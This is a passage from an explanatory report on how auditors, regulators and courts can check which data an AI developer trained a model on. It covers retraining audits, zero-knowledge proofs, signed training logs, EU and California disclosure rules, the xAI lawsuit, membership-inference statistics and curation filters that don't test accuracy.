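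Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% as much computation as training. The estimate covers the checks on the seed and a memorization test on 1% of the documents, and it assumes that running the model on a document takes a third as much computation as training on it. It doesn't include retraining, the only one of the tests that can confirm a developer added data.

### Undeclared data

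The cost of retraining depends on how well the developer has hidden the extra data. Suppose a run has 100 equal segments and an auditor retrains five of them, chosen at random. If there are undeclared data in 20 segments, the chance that the auditor picks none of those is:

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

Retraining five segments therefore gives the auditor about a 68% chance of catching the developer and takes about 5% of the compute used in the original run. Retraining 13 would raise the chance to just over 95%. But if all the undeclared data are in one segment, retraining five gives only a 5% chance, and the auditor would have to retrain 95 for a 95% chance.

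Auditors can improve these odds by starting with segments in which the weights moved unusually far. However, Choi and colleagues concede that a developer can still add a modest amount of data in a few segments without being caught. They say their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. This gap is serious because a few documents can be enough to change how a model behaves. The method also can't detect slight edits made directly to the weights, and a developer might disguise a large change by using a lower learning rate than it reported. The tests can support the claim that a model was trained mostly on the declared data, but not the "and no others" in premise 2.

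The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a large part of how developers now build models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer trains it using scores for those attempts. The attempts and scores don't exist until the run is under way, so the developer can't compute a seed from them beforehand. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes reinforcement learning after pretraining as increasingly important to the abilities of the most advanced systems.

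The checker also needs access to the developer's data, weights and code, and hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that is disconnected from outside networks.

Even a perfect result would apply only to the weights the checker examined. If the developer fine-tunes the model afterwards, that creates a new model with additional training data. Verified inference can help by showing whether the answers customers receive come from the audited weights.

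### Zero-knowledge proofs of each training step

Cryptography can check the whole training run without revealing the data. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof of training as showing that a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset while revealing nothing more about either. If a developer proves every step, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, the developer cannot train on an undeclared document between steps. The auditor therefore doesn't need to rely on a random sample of segments, which could miss the one where such a document was used.

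Such a proof also links ZkAudit's queries over hidden data to the model. Allen and colleagues explain that the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data, so answers to later queries are about the data the model was trained on.

Proving that a training step was carried out is harder than proving that a model produced an answer, because the proof has to cover the backward pass and the weight update as well as the forward pass. The backward pass works out how each weight contributed to the error. *zkDL* (2023) was presented as the first zero-knowledge proof for training deep neural networks. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it handled models with tens of millions of parameters.

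*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles models with up to 13 billion parameters by proving a much smaller task, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is a type of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. On one graphics processor, the system, now called VeriLoRA, took 122 seconds to prove a single step for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

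Committing to the intermediate values took another 156 to 554 seconds per step, and each step used only one training example. For the slowest model, 10,000 such steps would take about 29 days for the proofs alone and about 93 days with the commitments.

The proof also leaves out most of the model's training data, because LoRA starts from a finished model and the proof covers only the fine-tuning, not the pretraining. VeriLoRA's protocol draws each batch of examples from the dataset before the three phases it proves, so an auditor also needs a guarantee that the batch came from the declared dataset.

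*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* tries to prove which data a model was trained on by linking each batch to a commitment to the dataset and combining the proofs of all the steps into one certificate. It reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step. But Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so these times can't be compared with VeriLoRA's.

Another problem is that these proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas graphics processors round as they go. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the proof therefore verifies a different computation from the one the hardware performed. They cite an estimate that older methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Balan and colleagues note that these proofs hide the data and the model but generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

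Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would avoid these problems. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and model design in advance, and publish hashes of intermediate results while training. Devices on the cables between machines would record the traffic, because otherwise the developer could fabricate consistent hashes for a run that never happened. An auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would prove in zero knowledge that the committed procedure produced the recorded values.

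They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working prototype is about three years away. The cost estimate doesn't include producing the proofs, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Because the auditor challenges only a sample of steps, a developer who used undeclared data in one step would again have a good chance of escaping detection.

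### Proving a score instead

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove each training step by proving only how the finished model scores on test texts. The developer first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then chooses the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer runs the model on the texts and proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights achieve a certain score, such as an average loss.

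Proving time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. It was 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main operations in the model, not a complete proof.

The name stands for "zero knowledge proof of training", but the proof establishes much less about the data than a proof of each training step would. Suppose a developer declares a corpus of medical journals, and the auditor tests the model on 50 recent medical articles. A low loss shows that the model predicts medical writing well. But a model trained on the same journals and a million undeclared forum posts might achieve the same score, as might one trained on different medical texts. The developer could even have copied the weights from someone else. Liang and colleagues make clear that their proof covers only the score, while earlier proofs of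 training establish that the model resulted from running a declared procedure on a committed dataset.

An auditor could use a particular document as the test text and treat an unusually low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it. This statistical judgement is called membership inference. The cryptography guarantees only that the developer reported the loss correctly.

### Training Witnesses

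Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine a signed log with random checks that run during training. A recording program on the developer's own machines does the following for every update to the weights:

1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, the current batch of data and the optimizer state, which is the running information that the training method carries from one step to the next.
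2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It uses the record so far to generate a random number, which selects about 1% of updates for a repeat.
4. If it selects the update, it runs the declared training step again and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and retires the signing key.

The developer can't tell which updates the program will repeat until after committing to the result. The developer also can't hide much data in the training code, because the protocol limits the code's size.

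Hashing every weight after every update would be too slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the smaller result, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. They prove that any change to the weights that leaves the sketch the same must alter many weights at once, which makes it easier for the other checks to find. They also tried to defeat the sketch on a 100-million-parameter model by searching for changes that would alter the model's behaviour on chosen texts but not the sketch. They report that the sketch detected every meaningful change.

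In Liu and Sharma's tests on a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The tests covered only ordinary pretraining and used 100 million tokens, about 1% as many as in the GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues. The system needs far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof of every training step. It records each batch as the model uses it, so it doesn't need the whole dataset in advance.

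The random checks work well against a developer who cheats often. If the program repeats 1% of updates, the chance that it catches at least one of k false updates is 1 − 0.99ᵏ:

| False updates | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Liu and Sharma tested undeclared data spread evenly through a training run and detected it almost every time at the levels that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. A developer could instead concentrate the data in one update, which in the GPT-2 run used 491,520 tokens, enough for about 490 documents of 1,000 tokens each. At a 1% checking rate, a single false update would pass on the first attempt 99 times out of 100. Liu and Sharma's estimate that an attacker would need 100 full training runs on average to get one past the checks at that rate does not apply to this case.

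The guarantee also depends on the recording program, which runs on machines that the developer controls. The part that signs the records is obfuscated, meaning its code is deliberately hard to read. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't imitate it, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the log. They call this an engineering assumption. Their mathematical proofs assume a stronger arrangement, in which cryptography guarantees that the signing part ran correctly. They used obfuscation instead to make the system faster, so the version with the low running time lacks the strongest guarantee.

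What outsiders can check depends on how much the developer discloses:

| What the developer discloses | Can outsiders confirm the declared training data? | Can they confirm that test questions stayed out of training? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, code and weights | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and test data, but not training data | No | Yes |
| Only access to the model through an online service | No | No |

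A checker needs the finished weights to compute their fingerprint and find it in the log, so customers who can only send questions to a company's servers can't do this check. The log also contains hashes of short runs of tokens, which can reveal passages copied from a test, but a paraphrase won't match.

### Trusted hardware

The developer could also run the training inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the processor hashes its code and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer controls, producing a signed statement called an attestation. An auditor can compare the hash with that of a training program that experts have already inspected.

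An attestation identifies the program, but not necessarily the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* warns that trusted hardware alone can't settle disputes about which data a developer used. An attestation would help with premise 2 only if the program hashed each document as it read it and included the dataset's root and a hash of the finished weights in the signed report. Someone would also need to check that the program can't take in data any other way.

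This approach avoids the enormous amount of computation needed to prove the arithmetic, and Xia and colleagues describe it as fast. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the protected area. If an attacker obtains a signing key or alters the protected memory, a false attestation could look exactly like a true one.

That may be acceptable to a company that already buys its processors from the same manufacturer, but less so to governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few companies own the designs, and estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

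Auditors can reduce their dependence on any one manufacturer. The working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic and rerunning a random sample of the work on separate machines with no outside connection. It also proposes repeating the computation on several kinds of trusted machine, so that a hidden flaw in one kind is less likely to affect the result. The design keeps the components that everyone has to trust as small as possible, and the paper treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible alternative once they mature.

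### What a perfect proof would establish

Suppose one of these methods worked perfectly and cost nothing. An auditor would know that the finished weights came from a particular billion documents, in a particular order, and nothing else. Premise 2 would be true. If the *Lancet* paper on hydroxychloroquine was among those documents, the proof would confirm that the developer had trained the model on it, but not that the patients it described were real.

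Adding outside evidence to the proof would not remove this limit. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that depend on answers from elsewhere, such as a person's judgement, a physical experiment or the web. It shows that, in a standard theoretical model, zero-knowledge proofs can't cover all such computations, but efficient proofs become possible if the source signs each answer. Surgisphere could have signed every record in its database, and a proof that relied on those signatures would have been valid even if the records were false.

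## Checking a developer's account of its data from outside

Newspapers, patient groups and regulators usually can't get a developer's checkpoints and training logs, so they have to rely on what the law makes the developer publish, what a court makes the developer hand over, or how the finished model behaves. Each of these can provide some evidence about premise 2, that the developer trained the model on certain data and no other data.

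### The EU's training-data summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and it applies to free and open-source models too. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what a summary must contain:

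| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of the large ones |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Limited information |
| Other private datasets | Their names if these are already public, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider collected | The crawlers and how they behaved, the collection period, the kinds of content, and the domain names that supplied the most content |
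| Users of the provider's services | Minimal information about the data collected |
| Text and other data generated by AI | The names of the models that generated them, if those are on the market, or otherwise some information about the models |

The list of domain names covers the top 10% by amount of content, or for small companies the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains. The provider gives the total size of each type of content, such as text or images, only as one of three very broad ranges, and doesn't have to disclose the mix of sources. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but it can leave out documents that the system retrieves during use, unless the model learns from them.

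If a developer collected pages from two million domains, its summary would list only 200,000 of them. If *The Lancet*'s domain were on the list, readers would know that the developer had used something from the journal's website, but not whether it had used the hydroxychloroquine paper. Readers might learn more from the collection period. If the developer reported the dates correctly, a crawl that ended in April 2020 can't contain the paper, which the journal published on 22 May.

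For domains outside the list, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular site.

The Commission expects providers to complete the summary accurately and in good faith, but the template doesn't ask whether the training data are accurate. Its questions about data processing concern copyright and the removal of illegal content. A false article that is perfectly legal raises neither issue. (Article 10 of the Act, on errors in data, is a separate rule.)

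The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission says the Office won't check whether a provider used particular works, so if a provider leaves a dataset out, someone else will probably have to discover it.

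### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have offered to the public since January 2022. A legal analysis published by Mondaq lists the 12 items that a developer must cover in a "high-level summary". Four of them could help a reader judge accuracy:

- The sources or owners of the datasets may have a track record that readers can examine.
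- The collection period shows which events and corrections came too late to be included.
- The developer must describe any cleaning or other changes and their purpose, which could include removing false statements.
- The developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated by software, which can introduce errors of its own.

The other eight cover the datasets' purpose, their size, the types of data, intellectual property, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, personal information, aggregate consumer information, and when the developer first used the datasets. A developer could answer all 12 without checking whether any document in the datasets is accurate.

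The law doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be. In their summaries, OpenAI and Anthropic both listed broad categories, such as publicly available information, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data, but neither named any datasets. Anthropic added that it collects web pages with a general-purpose crawler.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on one of their drawings. A developer's summary of its training data might give the illustrator a source and a collection period to look into, but California's law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. The law also has no enforcement provision of its own. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that the state's attorney general can enforce it through California's unfair competition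 law, but doesn't have to.

### What developers have published

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries that followed the EU template and found five by 12 January 2026. They designed a marking scheme of 242 measures based on earlier research into documentation quality. It divides a summary into eight parts and rates each for clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and comprehension.

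*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reports the results for five summaries of training data. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The other four passed, including Hugging Face's for SmolLM and Swiss AI's for Apertus, which received straight A's. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary in the EU format when the article appeared in March 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that large developers were taking advantage of the year between the duty taking effect and the start of enforcement.

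They also argue that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded companies can too. That is convincing with regard to effort, but a large company may be more worried about what a summary would reveal to competitors and to people who might sue it.

The grades rate the summaries rather than the data. In the scheme, "correctness" means that the summary's information is accurate, validated and reliable. A summary could correctly describe a corpus full of errors, and someone grading from the summary alone couldn't tell whether the developer had left out a dataset.

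The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal information requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, about their additional duties under Article 55. A request lets the regulator ask about what a summary leaves vague, but the reply is still the developer's own account until someone compares it with other evidence.

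### Trade secrets and the xAI lawsuit

Developers have a serious argument against publishing more. They spend heavily on choosing, combining and cleaning data. A competitor who learned the details could copy their approach without paying for the experiments behind it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argued that the law violates its right to free speech.

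In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training-data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The company hadn't shown specifically how its datasets differed from its competitors'. But the ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that Bernal also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

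xAI appealed. It argued that "consumer curiosity" isn't a sufficient reason for the law, as MLex (2026) reported in May. California replied that the law covers factual information that helps consumers choose between products, which it called "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They mentioned recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI.

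Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could undermine other AI transparency laws, including future ones.

Mondaq suggests that xAI's position is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty. But their summaries named no datasets, so their compliance shows only that a vague summary does little harm, and a list of datasets might do more. The trade-secret argument also applies mainly to publication. A developer could still show its data to an inspector in confidence, or use a zero-knowledge proof to answer questions about a corpus it has cryptographically committed to.

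Some supporters of disclosure want to know what data a developer removed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, and that without data transparency nobody can tell whether developers have done this. The point is fair, but a high-level summary can accurately report that a developer filtered its data even if the filter missed some of the dangerous material.

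### Contents and reasons

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that even a much more detailed list of contents wouldn't make developers accountable. A list shows what is in a dataset, but not why the developer included it or how anyone could contest the decision. Orr notes, for example, that outsiders don't know how the large developers' web crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sources. Orr adds that developers often improvise when building datasets, then write documentation that makes the process look orderly.

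A crawler that favours well-linked pages may collect a famous false paper and miss the little-read correction. An auditor could look for this problem if the developer explained how the crawler ranked pages, but a list of domains wouldn't reveal it.

For premise 2, though, the contents matter more than the reasons. An auditor can compare a list of datasets with server records, a commitment or the model's behaviour. A stated reason is harder to test, and a developer could give a good reason for every dataset it declared while leaving another out. Orr's argument supports asking for reasons as well as contents, but it doesn't make a detailed list less useful.

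### Evidence in court

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other through a process called discovery. This can produce much stronger evidence than a public summary because the opposing side's experts may be able to search the developer's data themselves. They could look for exact copies of an article, or for files that share long runs of words with it.

Finding a copy of an article on a developer's servers doesn't prove that the developer trained a model on it, because the developer may have downloaded the article and then filtered it out. The experts also need records that connect the file to a particular training run. If they find no copy, they have ruled it out only in the files they could search, in formats their software could read. The developer may have deleted earlier versions, or the court may have limited the search to certain datasets.

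A court will also order an inspection only if the records matter to a claim still before it, not just because someone wants to know what is in a corpus. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Wary of Authors' Bid for More Meta Records in AI Lawsuit* (2025) describes a hearing at which authors asked for more records from Meta. Judge Vince Chhabria questioned whether they needed the records. He told their lawyers that the authors had already lost their claims about Meta's use of their works for training, and that only a claim about distribution remained.

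A publisher may also need some evidence that a model was trained on its work before a court will consider the question. In a case between the press publisher Like Company and Google, a court in Budapest asked the EU's Court of Justice how copyright law applies to chatbots. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the Court but doesn't bind it, finds nothing to support the assumption that Google trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles. Szpunar therefore considers the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible, though he goes on to discuss them. He accepts that the Gemini chatbot had presumably retrieved the articles to answer users' questions.

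If a chatbot repeats an article, it may have retrieved the article just before answering, so the answer isn't good evidence that the developer trained the model on it. But the publisher can't easily get better evidence, because the developer holds the training records.

### Membership inference

A person who can't see the training data may still be able to use membership inference, which treats unusually good prediction of a text as a sign that the model was trained on it.

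One common measure is perplexity. The tester runs a text of L tokens through the model and records the probability p that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × sum of log p over all tokens)

If the model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.83. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better, which is stronger evidence that it was trained on that text. But a model can also predict a simple or conventional text well without having seen it. Another measure, Min-K%, uses only the tokens with the lowest probabilities, such as unusual names and numbers. With K set to 50 in this example, it averages the natural logarithms of the two lowest probabilities, which gives −1.39. A higher value is stronger evidence of training.

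Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, combine such measures into a test with a controlled error rate. To test a long document, their method:

1. splits the document into chunks and calculates several measures for each
2. combines the measures into one score per chunk, with weights learned from a small set of documents whose training status is known
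3. compares each chunk's score with those of chunks known to be absent from the training data, which gives a p-value
4. combines the chunks' p-values into a document score that gives the strongest evidence extra weight
5. compares the document score with those of other documents known to be absent.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the text was not in the training data. Step 4 converts each chunk's p-value into cot(πp) and averages the results. A p-value of 0.5 contributes zero, while 0.001 contributes about 318, so one chunk with a strong signal can decide the result for a document of eight chunks.

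Step 5 ranks the document under test among the documents known to be absent. If there are 99 absent documents and two score at least as high as the one under test, its p-value is (1 + 2)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. With 99 comparison documents, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01, so an auditor who wants stronger evidence needs more of them.

### How well the tests work

Niu and colleagues tested documents from pretraining and from fine-tuning. The table shows how many of the training documents each test caught when the auditor allowed it to wrongly flag 1% of the documents not used in training. The last column gives the chance that a training document scores higher than one not used in training. Random guessing would give 50%.

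| Documents and model | Test | Training documents caught | Chance of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, pretraining, 6.9 billion parameters | Perplexity alone | 4.2% | 53.4% |
| Same papers and model | Min-K% alone | 3.8% | 54.4% |
| Same papers and model | Combined method | 15.6% | 75.5% |
| Synthetic texts, fine-tuning, 2.8 billion parameters | Combined method | 15.2% | 84.8% |
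| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning, 3 billion parameters | Combined method | 53.5% | 97.0% |

On the scientific papers, the two simple measures were barely better than guessing. The combined method did much better but still missed about 84% of the papers. Niu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves a stronger signal because developers often train on the same documents several times. They used ten passes over the synthetic texts and two over the medical records. In the fine-tuning tests, the auditor could also compare the model with the version from before fine-tuning, which makes the change easier to see.

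These models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how well the method would work on the largest commercial models. The auditor also needs the probability of each token in a text of their choice, which a service that returns only finished answers doesn't provide.

A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. Suppose an auditor thinks a paper has an even chance of being in the training data. At the table's rates for scientific papers, a positive result from the combined method would raise that chance to about 94%, while a negative result would lower it only to about 46%.

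Positive results are less convincing when the developer trained on few of the tested documents. If an auditor tests 1,000 papers and the developer trained on 100 of them, the combined method should flag about 16 papers correctly and 9 wrongly. More than a third of the flagged papers would be false positives, even though the false-positive rate is only 1%.

### Testing a whole collection

Niu and colleagues limit false accusations with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor chooses the largest acceptable share of false accusations, q, and sorts the documents' p-values from smallest to largest. With m documents, the procedure finds the highest position r at which the p-value is no more than (r/m) × q, then flags every document up to that position.

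For example, an auditor might set q at 10% and get p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60 for five documents. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third p-value is within its limit and the last two aren't, so the procedure flags the first three documents. Over many audits, no more than 10% of the flags should be wrong on average, as long as the comparison documents are suitable.

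Because the procedure is cautious, it identified only about 11% to 13% of the scientific papers in a collection even when all of them had been in the training data. It worked much better on the medical records, identifying about 75% when half of the collection had been used.

Testing whether a collection was used is easier than identifying which of its documents were, because weak evidence from many documents can add up. The test compares the collection's scores with those of documents known to be absent from the training data, then repeatedly shuffles the two groups together to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. When half of the scientific papers in a collection had been in the training data, the test detected a difference about 75% of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100. Applied to individual papers in the same collections, the Benjamini–Hochberg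 procedure identified fewer than 10% of those that had been used.

A publisher might obtain strong evidence that a developer used some of its journals, even if it can't identify many of the articles. That evidence could help in a copyright dispute, but it would be less useful to someone who wants to know whether the developer used one particular retracted paper.

### The need for a known false-positive rate

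All these error rates depend on the documents the auditor uses for comparison. To prove that a model was trained on an article, an auditor needs to know how often the test would flag such an article if the model had not been trained on it. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model many times without the article, which nobody outside the company can do. The auditor has to use other documents instead, and they may differ from the article in ways that affect the score.

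Differences in publication date are a common problem when testing whether a model was trained on particular texts. One of the datasets that Niu and colleagues used treats books from 2021 or earlier as likely training data and books from 2023 as absent. A test might separate the two groups because the newer books mention newer events, or because other texts quote the older books more often, so it could look accurate even if it couldn't detect training. Niu and colleagues warn that differences in topic, date or source can affect scores, yet they also suggest using texts published after a model's release as the documents known to be absent. Those documents would be newer than the texts being tested unless the tested texts were also published after the release, in which case the model couldn't have been trained on them.

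The mathematical guarantee allows for imperfect comparisons, but it can become much weaker. If the actual pattern of scores differs from the ideal one by up to δ, the guaranteed limit on false positives rises by δ, so a 1% limit becomes 6% when δ is 5%. One experiment on the medical records included more long answers among the comparison documents. When 10% of the records under test had been used in training, the share of false accusations rose above the 10% target.

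Random selection can solve this problem if the data owner plans ahead. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings of the same length, picks one at random to publish on a web page, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later, it measures how well a model predicts each string. If the developer didn't train on the page or a copy of it, the published string has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one the model predicts best. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data, because it made the random choice itself.

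An owner could do the same with ordinary writing by preparing 200 similar articles and tossing a coin for each one to decide whether to publish or withhold it. The withheld articles would then be a fair comparison, because they would not differ systematically from the published ones in date, topic or style.

Neither method helps with documents already public, such as the hydroxychloroquine paper. A developer's cleaning software might delete a random string as meaningless text, and the model might not memorize a string that appeared only once. A positive result shows only that the text reached the training data, perhaps through a copy on another website.

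### Presence, absence and completeness

The routes differ most in what they can establish about a document that the developer didn't mention:

| Route | The developer used a document | The developer didn't use a document | The declaration is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Usually names a broad source at most | Possible if the declared sources or dates exclude it, and the summary is true | Only the developer's word |
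| Search under a court order | Strong evidence if records link the file to the training run | Covers only the files that the experts could search | Depends on the developer handing over everything |
| Membership inference | Good evidence if the comparison documents are suitable | Weak, because the test misses many training documents | No evidence |
| Randomly published text | Strong evidence with a known error rate | Weak, because the model may not remember the text | No evidence |

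An outsider can disprove a declaration much more easily than confirm it. One document that the developer used but didn't declare is enough to show that the declaration is incomplete. But no number of negative results can show that it's complete, because the outsider has to guess what might be missing.

Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool along with its information requests. An employee who worked on the corpus wouldn't have to guess what it contains. They could reveal an undeclared dataset that a correctly completed template would never show, and tell investigators which records to ask for.

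## Accuracy: checking what a large corpus says

Even a complete and honest list of training data would leave open the argument's third premise, that what the data say is accurate. Data are accurate if what they assert agrees with the facts. Developers and regulators also care about other properties, and a false document can have all of them:

- A quality score is a filter's rating of a text, usually for its style or usefulness. A fluent article that gives a hospital's 43 deaths as 4 can score highly.
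- A corpus is internally consistent if none of its statements contradict each other. If every page about the hospital copies the figure of 40 from the same report, the pages are consistent and wrong.
- A representative corpus reflects the mix of people, subjects or views in some larger population. If 10% of web pages about a disease recommend a useless cure, about 10% of the pages in a representative sample will too.
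- Data have a lawful origin if the developer had the right to use them. The 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* is out of copyright, but much of its medicine is out of date.

### Deciding what counts as an error

An auditor has to work out what a document asserts before checking it. Arthur Conan Doyle's stories place Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. No such detective lived there, but Doyle wasn't claiming otherwise, and a model needs the statement to answer questions about the stories. An auditor can't skip fiction, because novels also make claims about real places and events. Similarly, nobody can check a reviewer's opinion that a restaurant's soup is too salty, but the same review may give the wrong opening hours.

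The accuracy of other statements depends on their context. A 2015 news article that calls Barack Obama the US president was accurate when it was published, but if the developer's cleaning software removes the date, the sentence looks like a false claim about the present. A fact-checking article may quote the claim that vaccines contain microchips to refute it, and software that checks one sentence at a time will count the quotation as an error.

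Experts disagree on some questions, such as how much a higher minimum wage reduces employment. An auditor who marks one side as wrong is taking a side in the dispute. The auditor could instead check whether each document describes the disagreement fairly, but a document can fail that test without containing any false statements.

Even for plain factual text, the error rate depends on how the auditor counts claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compares programs that split text into separate claims for checking. From the same sentences, VeriScore extracted 7,475 claims and DnD extracted 29,036. If 300 claims were false, the error rate would be 4% by VeriScore's count and 1% by DnD's. The share of documents with an error also depends on their length, because a long document has more chances to contain one.

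### What curation filters measure

Developers discard most of the web before training. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes an English corpus of 24 trillion tokens that the company Essential AI made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The company kept 23.6 billion of 248.4 billion documents after removing duplicates, other languages and poor text. Its quality rules rejected pages with fewer than 50 words, for example, and pages that repeated too many phrases, but no rule checked whether a page's statements were true.

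Many developers add filters that use a model to score each document. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the common types, and *Essential-Web v1.0* describes two of the corpora in the table in more detail. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Filter | Corpus that used it | What it measures | False document that could pass |
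|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | CCNet | How closely the wording resembles Wikipedia's | A hoax in the style of an encyclopedia |
| Trained classifier | DCLM-baseline | Resemblance to example instructions and to posts on a forum for simple explanations | A clear explanation of a false theory |
| Language model's rating | FineWeb-Edu | Educational value | A well-organized history lesson with the wrong dates |
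| Blocklist | C4 | Whether the site or its words are on a list | A politely worded falsehood on an unlisted site |

These filters can also make a corpus less representative without making it more accurate. Ziems and colleagues note that a filter based on Wikipedia mostly keeps neutral, third-person text in Standard American English. They cite research which found that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

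Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style alone can change a filter's decision. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. All three filters they tested gave the rewrites higher average scores. At a threshold of 3 on a scale of 0 to 5, FineWeb-Edu's filter admitted an extra 6% or 7% of the documents after rewriting (the paper gives both figures). A rewrite that preserves the information can't make a false document true, so the filter was responding to something other than accuracy.

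Part of the problem was the ratings used to train the filter, which came from a language model. When people rated 100 documents using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. But these were the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary documents.

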